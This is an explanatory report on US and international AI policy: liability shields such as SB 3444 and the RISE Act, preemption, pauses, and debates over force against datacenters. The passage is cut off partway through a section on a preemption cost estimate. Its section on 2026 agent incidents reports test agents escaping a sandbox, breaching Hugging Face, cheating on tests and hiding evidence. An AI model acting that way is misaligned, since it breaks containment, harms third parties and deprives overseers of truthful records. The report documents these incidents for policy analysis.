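# Policy responses to AI risk, from legal protection of developers to attacks on datacenters, and why people disagree so widely

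## What is being proposed, from shielding developers to destroying datacenters?

Policy responses to AI risk are measures that governments, companies and private groups take or propose to limit the harm that advanced AI could do. They include ordinary legislation, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and ideas with few precedents outside arms control, such as a treaty to stop the training of more capable systems. Some proposals instead protect developers, either from lawsuits or from fifty different sets of state rules. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes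 them as eager to use their majorities on AI but without a settled plan.

### Four risks and some basic terms

People who want rules for AI usually have one or more of four dangers in mind. The most obvious is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to write malicious code, run a fraud or get help with a weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from November, rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and finds that recorded incidents are rising fast. Its incident counts come from a monitor that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles from news coverage, so part of the rise may reflect increased reporting. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis on which over 100 experts advised, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models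 in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

AI systems can cause harm by accident, such as by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad advice. The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer and give people less chance to step in. The extreme case is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it.

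Concentration of power is a danger even if the technology works as its makers intend, because whoever controls the best systems could gain wealth and influence that nobody else can check. Reducing this danger also conflicts with reducing the other three dangers. Publishing a model's inner workings for anyone to use spreads power more widely, as *Mapping AI Policy* points out, but it also makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

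Most proposals apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights, which are a vast number of numerical settings, until the model performs better on a very large body of data. This process, called a training run, takes place in one or more datacenters, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power and cooling they need. Datacenters also run finished models for customers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

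Since so few companies can afford that, lawmakers often identify frontier developers by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A failed Utah bill used the same threshold but reserved its heaviest duties for companies that also earn at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

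### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July as a security incident during a model evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026), and investigators found that agents had cheated on tests and tried to hide or erase the evidence. OpenAI also admitted in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were already breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

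By 24 August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI, which co-hosted a discussion of them. There, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of US policy, said the issues had moved "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

The Hugging Face breach was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since people regained control and could reconstruct what had happened. It bears more directly on their report's narrower finding that tests before release were becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes. In July the testing itself caused the damage, which is awkward for the many proposals that rely on testing as the remedy.

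Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on safety disclosure, which the company had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early September, both the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Some of the year's legislation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law on 6 July, two weeks before the disclosure (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after the disclosure, too soon for the breach to explain much of its drafting.

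### The range of proposals

By December 2026 the main proposals ran from legal protection for developers to open violence.

| Proposal | Who acts | Degree of coercion | A leading backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | Legislatures | None on developers; people who suffer harm lose a remedy | OpenAI, for an Illinois bill |
| Preemption (federal law displaces state law) | Congress | Falls on states, which lose the power to enforce their own rules | The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group |
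| Voluntary commitments | Developers | None beyond reputation | Developers themselves; 12 published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Disclosure and audits | State legislatures, Congress | Low: fines for failing to publish, report or submit to audit | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the Illinois audit law |
| Licensing or prior approval | A national regulator | Medium to high: the regulator can block a model | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for a power to block unsafe models |
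| Strict liability | Courts | Medium to high: developers pay for harm even without fault | Gabriel Weil, a law professor |
| Pause | Congress and a new federal department | High: a temporary ban on training, with criminal penalties | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |
| International halt | States, by treaty | Very high: inspections, then sanctions or force | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit |
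| Sabotage or strikes by states | Intelligence services and armed forces | Extreme: cyberattack or physical destruction | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as deterrence |
| Violence by individuals | Private persons | Extreme, and criminal | None; lone attackers and anonymous militants have claimed it |

Some of these proposals combine different kinds of measures. The Illinois shield, SB 3444, is the most favourable to developers, but it includes a disclosure rule. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, only if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety, security and transparency reports, according to a WIRED article that SoylentNews reposted. The bills from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until a new department had its staff and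 safety rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Trump administration has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before release.

### Risk, authority and force

Each position in the table combines separate judgments about how much risk there is, who should act, and how much force is acceptable, so the order from top to bottom does not rank people by how afraid they are.

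Amodei and Casar both take seriously the prospect of AI that people cannot control. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, a government power to block models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Casar answered the same night that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They disagree about how much the state should forbid and what rivals abroad would do in the meantime. In a LawAI essay on automating compliance with regulation, the co-authors place themselves on generally opposing sides of the regulation debate, one favouring significant intervention and one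 favouring lighter regulation for now, but they write that both sides expect AI to bring dramatic new capabilities, some of them dangerous. Much of the disagreement they describe is about when rules should begin.

The fight over preemption is mainly about who should act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, wrote the Utah bill that the Republican White House told his colleagues it was "categorically opposed" to. At a panel in December, he argued that states should be free to experiment. Matt Schruers of the tech trade group wanted one national standard, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three agreed AI needs more oversight. Preemption could therefore make regulation stricter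 or looser. A strong federal law that replaced state rules could restrict developers more than most states do now. One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act now favours floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The proposals are also hard to rank by how forceful they are. Licensing works before any harm occurs and strict liability mostly afterwards, a difference that *Mapping AI Policy* treats as basic to the design of any rule. Strict liability needs no new agency and forbids nothing in advance, but one large judgment could bankrupt a developer that a licensing office would have approved. Which is harsher depends on whether the harm happens. The case for prevention is stronger when the damage can't be undone, because compensation is worth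 little after a catastrophe. But prevention requires officials to predict the harm, and they may forbid useful things if they guess badly.

Within five months in 2026, OpenAI testified for the liability shield, endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois and asked California for a tougher disclosure law, so its position can't be placed on a single spectrum.

### Three meanings of "bombing datacenters"

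The most notorious phrase in the debate covers three acts that have little in common besides the target.

One proposal is to enforce a treaty by military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. He meant this as a last resort for enforcing an international ban on large training runs. Governments would first agree on a public limit and a way to check it, and would use force only against someone who broke the limit and would not stop. The limit would also bind the states that enforce it.

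Deterrence between rival states needs no agreement. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed such a system in 2025 with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they named it, each power refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as physical strikes. Each government decides for itself what counts as a threat. Unlike a party to Yudkowsky's treaty, it can also keep building advanced AI while threatening to sabotage a rival's.

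The remaining meaning is private crime, in which a person or small group with no legal authority sets fire to a building, cuts its power or attacks people who work on AI. No rule sets out what the target could do to end the attacks, and no government is accountable for them. A person can consistently support the treaty and condemn the arsonist, just as someone can support the police power to force doors without sympathizing with vigilantes. Whether talk of airstrikes makes private attacks more likely is a separate, empirical question.

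Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new datacenters earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The moratorium would stop construction by ordinary law and belongs under none of these headings.

### Dispersion, polarisation and sorting

News coverage tends to divide the people in this debate into two camps. The best-known version of this split dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms that AI companies were already causing, and commentators began to describe an "ethics" camp worried about bias and exploitation and a "safety"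 camp worried about extinction.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that this picture of two camps is a caricature. They accept that the camps differ, mainly over how likely uncontrollable AI is, but also over whether to prioritize the greatest number of people or those who already bear the heaviest burdens. But they list many other disputes, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether a global race exists and what follows from it, and whether freely released models are dangerous. People's answers may correlate with the two camps, but plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither. The camps also share some views, including distrust of the companies and support for many of the same policies. The paper draws on published arguments and has no survey, so it can show that mixed positions exist but not how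 common they are.

The terms dispersion, polarisation and sorting help to describe such a pattern more exactly. Suppose ten people rate the danger of AI from 1 to 10. If their answers are spread evenly across the scale, their views have high dispersion. If five people answer 2 and five answer 9, their views are polarised, because they cluster at two ends. Sorting is how closely people's answers line up with a group they belong to, such as a political party. If each cluster contains three members of one party and two of the other, there is no sorting, because knowing a person's party gives no clue to their answer. If people then switched parties until everyone who answered 2 was in one and everyone who answered 9 was in the other, sorting would be complete, but dispersion and polarisation would be unchanged because nobody's answer had changed.

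Legislators who disagree sharply can still pass a bill across party lines as long as each party contains some of both opinions. Once opinion has sorted by party, the result depends on which party holds the majority. Bristow and colleagues add that low sorting leaves room for "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because their own side would not have expected it. They also say that heavy sorting raises the risk of destructive conflict.

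In 2024 they judged that the divide on AI had not become fully partisan. The signs from late 2026 are mixed. Fiefia, a Republican, defends state safety laws against a Republican White House, and in November House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. But that same month, according to Lau and colleagues, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act was rewriting it and might go ahead without the Republican who had introduced it with her in July.

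## What would it mean to shield AI developers from lawsuits?

A liability shield is a law that bars or limits lawsuits against a developer for harm its AI contributed to. A US federal bill from 2025 would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products, while the Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect them after some of the largest disasters. Other proposals would make developers easier to sue so that they take more care.

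### Suing a developer today

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which comes mostly from the states. The most common claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the harm. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however severe the harm.

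Product liability can reach further. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful, though the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) explains that US law generally applies strict liability to products and negligence to services. It is unclear whether an advanced AI model is a product or a service. It is also unclear whether Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers a chatbot's answers, since the chatbot writes them itself but in response to a user's prompt. No court had settled that question when the institute wrote in June 2024.

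The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT gave him step-by-step instructions, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. The family of a school shooting victim has also sued OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the shooter, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May 2026. In cases like these, a court would normally ask what safeguards were reasonable and whether they would have changed the outcome. Where a shield applies, the court doesn't consider those questions. The claimant also loses the chance to obtain internal documents that a court can order the company to hand over once a case is under way.

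### Immunity when professionals use AI

The narrower shield is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, has a licence, a duty of care to clients and independent judgment about the tools they use. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover the maker of a small program for reading X-rays as well as OpenAI. It would also cover a company that sells another firm's model under its own brand.

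The bill is based on the view that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools but need better information to do so. A developer would therefore have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both current. The model card would cover the sources of training data, the tests, the product's performance and limits, and the safeguards against errors. The model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text that a model receives before a user's question and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and the ways the product tends to fail.

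Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumour. The patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice. But if the radiologist had good reason to trust the tool, that claim would fail, and the patient would bear the loss because the RISE Act would block a claim against the developer, even if the developer had been careless. The bill defines "error" to include false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers some of the cases where a negligence claim would be strongest.

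The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. People could also still sue under state law for fraud, for knowing misrepresentation or over uses outside professional work. A teenager talking to a chatbot at home is not using it through a learned professional, so the bill would not stop a case like the Raines'. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product can fail. If it misses that deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Patients hurt during the 30 days might have no claim, unless the developer was reckless in not disclosing the problem.

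As of April 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction on 12 June 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covers much larger harms and far fewer companies. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed it on 4 February 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

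Under the bill, a "critical harm" must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the bill's text, a weapon counts only if the casualties or damage reach the threshold, though some news coverage, such as *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), lists weapons as a separate kind of critical harm.

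These definitions have some odd results. If an AI agent acting alone injured one person, that person could sue the developer for negligence, but if the same failure seriously injured 100 people, none of them could. If a hacker directed a model to do $2 billion of damage without using one of the listed weapons, the shield apparently would not apply, because a person was in charge.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety assessments when it releases the model. It could write much of the protocol as a high-level summary and redact proprietary information. It could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. On a plain reading, a developer that stopped following its protocol the day after release would keep its immunity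 unless its conduct was reckless. The conditions are also written for models that have been released. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach in July, and a court applying SB 3444 to a similar but far larger accident would have to decide how the conditions apply to an unreleased model.

The shield has an exception for intentional or reckless harm, but not for negligence. A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and disregards it, and negligent if it takes too little care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that this is an unusual standard for very dangerous activities, for which the company's state of mind typically doesn't matter. She also expected intent to be very hard to prove. The standard can also reward ignorance, because a developer whose own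 staff measured and recorded a danger is easier to prove reckless than one that never looked. The protocol should reduce this problem, since it has to describe how the developer tests for foreseeable harms, but the developer chooses the tests.

OpenAI now denies that it supported the shield. In April its spokesperson said that the company supported "approaches like this", and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for the bill. According to Transformer, she told the Illinois Senate in writing in May that OpenAI did not support the "liability safe harbor" and had merely been silent about it. Her denial is hard to accept because SB 3444 makes publishing a safety protocol only a condition of immunity, so without the immunity almost nothing in the bill would bind a developer. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

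SB 3444 never got out of committee. In April Cunningham himself called it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, still listed that as the latest action.

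### The rival bill in Illinois

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since the bill still allowed lawsuits over smaller harms and reckless conduct. The company backed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or SB 3261, which contained no liability shield.

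Under SB 3261, a frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not use or deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to the state attorney general within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Companies whose chatbots have at least a million monthly users and are likely to attract children would also have to plan for risks to minors and report incidents in which a child died or was injured.

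SB 3261 would create no new right to sue developers when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe distress, although Munis reported that it would make them liable. The attorney general could seek penalties for breaking the bill's rules, up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer and up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider, but these would not compensate the family. The family would keep any claims it already had under ordinary tort law. Those claims might become easier to prove, because a developer that broke its own published plan would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

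SB 3261 did not pass under its own number. Lawmakers turned to SB 315, which became the audit law that Governor Pritzker signed in July. Transformer describes SB 315 as the same bill, first introduced as SB 3261, but its title matches that of a third proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), so its drafters probably drew on both. The law gives individuals no new right to sue apart from its whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

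### Making developers easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would move the law in the opposite direction from the RISE Act. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle by statute whether they are products or services.

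PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a claimant could win under the bill: the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate instructions or warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within a four-year limit, according to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Companies that deploy someone else's model could be liable if they modified or misused it. The bill would also allow suits filed after it became law over harm that happened before, which the firm thinks raises questions of fairness and due process. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill only as introduced.

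Some state lawmakers are making similar efforts. An Illinois bill, HB 5044, draws on a model bill from the civil liberties group EPIC. According to EPIC (2026), it would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.

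The Future of Life Institute's proposal targets the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than about 10^25 operations would be strictly liable for the harm they cause. Between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The burden of proof matters because the developer knows how it tested the model and the injured person usually doesn't. The institute also wants joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the bill. Otherwise, the injured person might have to work out whether the fault lay with the original developer, a firm that adapted the model or the business that put it in an app.

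The strict rule rests on an old legal category, the abnormally dangerous activity. This is an activity that creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not in common usage. The Future of Life Institute argues that running a nuclear power plant meets the first test because an accident is unlikely but could be extremely severe. It argues that advanced AI is similar, because AI is too unpredictable for care to remove the danger and very few companies can afford to train it.

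The second part of that argument is getting weaker. It works if the relevant activity is training frontier models, but a court might instead consider their use, which is already common. Training at this scale is also becoming less rare. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and the institute's threshold is ten times lower. Congress could impose strict liability by statute without relying on the old category, but it would then need a better justification than rarity.

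### The case for a shield

Supporters of shields argue that developers and their customers need to know what they could be held liable for. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability has slowed the adoption of useful AI in medicine, law and finance. That is a good reason to have a clear rule, but a rule that made developers pay could be just as clear. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would also establish who is responsible. SB 3444 would have provided less certainty than its supporters suggested, since an Illinois statute generally cannot prevent people from suing under another state's law. Its shield would also have ended as soon as federal rules created overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if those rules offered no immunity.

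The argument from innovation is better, but it is mainly an argument against strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even when it had taken reasonable care. Imagine a diagnostic tool that saves 1,000 lives a year and causes ten deaths through its mistakes. Patients get most of the benefit, while the developer gets only a licence fee. If the developer had to pay in full for all ten deaths, the fee might not cover the cost, and it might withdraw a tool that saves far more people than it kills. Under negligence law, it would pay only for deaths that reasonable care would have prevented, and there is much less reason to protect it from paying for those. A shield could still be worthwhile if courts judged AI so badly that careful developers often lost, but neither bill's supporters have shown that this happens.

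Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a version of the innovation argument against the AI LEAD Act, quoting Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. He believes that strict liability would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a poor example because its predictions mostly go to researchers, who test them before anything reaches a patient, and because a claimant would still have to prove that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A developer who gives away a model and earns nothing from it would have more to fear.

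The same article argues that people who misuse a tool should bear the blame, as they do with guns. This is reasonable when someone deliberately misuses a well-designed product, and the AI LEAD Act already protects developers in many such cases because it requires proof of a defect or some other failing by the developer. But the argument doesn't support the part of SB 3444 that covers AI acting without meaningful human intervention. There may be no human wrongdoer in such a case, so if the law also protects the developer, the victims may have nobody to sue.

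Supporters also present a shield as a fair exchange, in which the public gives up some legal claims for information it would not otherwise get. The RISE Act does offer a real exchange, because its model specification would reveal instructions that companies could otherwise keep secret. The public would also give up only a limited set of claims, since patients and clients could still sue the professional. Illinois would have had a worse deal under SB 3444. California and New York already require safety disclosures from large developers, and Illinois later required disclosure and audits in SB 315 without giving up anyone's right to sue. Munis quotes Weil calling SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible", because companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

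### What a $50 billion developer could pay

Weil's main objection is that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to worry about these risks. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its AI causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion a year. But the developer could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, so its expected payment is 1/1,000 of that, or $50 million a year. Other people bear the remaining 95 percent of the expected harm.

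Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster at a cost of $200 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But under strict liability it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

Negligence law gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive to buy the safeguard. Under this rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts agreed that reasonable care included the safeguard, buying it would save the developer the whole $50 million, not half. That is still too little to justify spending $200 million. But a safeguard that cost $30 million and worked equally well would be worth buying under negligence and not under strict liability. However, a court has to know which safeguards were reasonable, and the claimant has to prove that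 the developer left one out. The Future of Life Institute favours strict liability because it doubts that reasonable care can make the most advanced systems safe. The table compares these rules with some alternatives.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year without the safeguard | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the developer could pay in full | $1 billion | $500 million |
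| Strict liability | $50 million | $25 million |
| Negligence, if reasonable care includes the safeguard | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shield, if the developer is not reckless | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability with $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $150 million | $75 million |
| Strict liability with $1 trillion of compulsory insurance | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Punitive damages after the disaster | $50 million | $25 million |
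| $19 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident | About $1 billion | About $500 million |

A shield reduces the developer's expected cost from $50 million to nothing. This is a small change compared with $1 billion of expected harm, and supporters of a shield could fairly say that lawsuits were never going to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. The shield does more damage when the developer could afford to pay for the harm. A $10 billion accident with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has an expected harm of $100 million a year. A strictly liable developer bears all of that, so it has reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. SB 3444 would apply from $1 billion upwards, so it would remove this incentive in the range where it works best.

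The leading companies are worth much more than $50 billion. Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer. Even a company of that size might be unable to pay for most of a trillion-dollar disaster, because its valuation depends largely on the profits investors expect in the future. They would expect far less after such a disaster, and the victims could collect only from the value that remained.

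Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk in advance. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and the safeguard would halve it. The developer would get this saving only if the insurer could check that the safeguard works and lowered the premium to match. Someone would also have to provide $1 trillion of cover, which no single insurer could do. With $100 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the developer only $75 million a year, including the reduced risk to its own assets.

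Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies fund shared insurance pools that pay out once a plant's own insurance runs out. The pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to PPC Land. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks compulsory insurance would be a decent step for AI because insurers would have to work out how large the risks are. That would be useful, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and a bad estimate would give developers a bad incentive. Scientists have a reasonably clear idea of how to prevent nuclear accidents, and the government regulates plants accordingly. Weil argues that if the government covered the most extreme AI losses without similar regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them. Liability insurance also does little good if developers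 are shielded from lawsuits, because it covers only what they legally owe.

Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, meant to punish and deter. After the trillion-dollar disaster they would achieve nothing, because the developer would already be bankrupt. They could work if courts awarded them earlier, for smaller accidents caused by the same flaw, an approach Weil favours. Suppose a flaw that could lead to the disaster also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. The developer's expected payments for the disaster fall $950 million a year short of the expected harm. To close that gap, a court would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident, which the company could still pay.

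That would be 190 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would add only $45 million a year to the developer's expected costs. A court would also need evidence that the small accident had come close to a catastrophe, and courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. If a catastrophe left nobody able to sue, as human extinction would, the developer would never pay, so only measures that take effect beforehand could change its behaviour.

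## Should one national law replace state AI laws?

Congress can preempt state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter requirements, or a floor, which stops them only from imposing weaker ones.

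Preemption became the main fight over AI in Congress because the states were passing laws and Congress was not. In 2025, the question of who should govern AI went from an abstract concern to a central policy issue, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Technology companies have struggled to stop state bills one at a time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported. A single act of Congress could override such laws in every state, which is why technology companies want preemption and people who want strict rules fear it.

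### The case for one light rule

A developer usually sells the same model across the whole country, so every state's rules affect it. If the rules differ without contradicting each other, the company can often satisfy them all by obeying the strictest. Five different deadlines for reporting an accident are a nuisance, but a company that meets the shortest meets them all. Contradictory rules are a more serious problem. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of CCIA, speaking at the December panel on preemption, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

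Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of certain states. A legal team is a much bigger expense for a company with ten employees than for Google. But this is a weak argument against state laws on frontier models, which mostly exempt small companies. It is stronger against state rules on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, but the leading bill in Congress would leave most of those rules in place.

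Supporters also cite competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. That undermines the claim that regulation itself makes a country fall behind, but because China's rules are national, they don't show what effect fifty different state laws would have.

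Some supporters want preemption to start before the national rules are ready. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asked Congress in January to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while it developed a lasting framework. Companies would get relief at once, while the public would have to trust Congress to complete that framework.

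### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

Preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, calculated this figure by adding two others.

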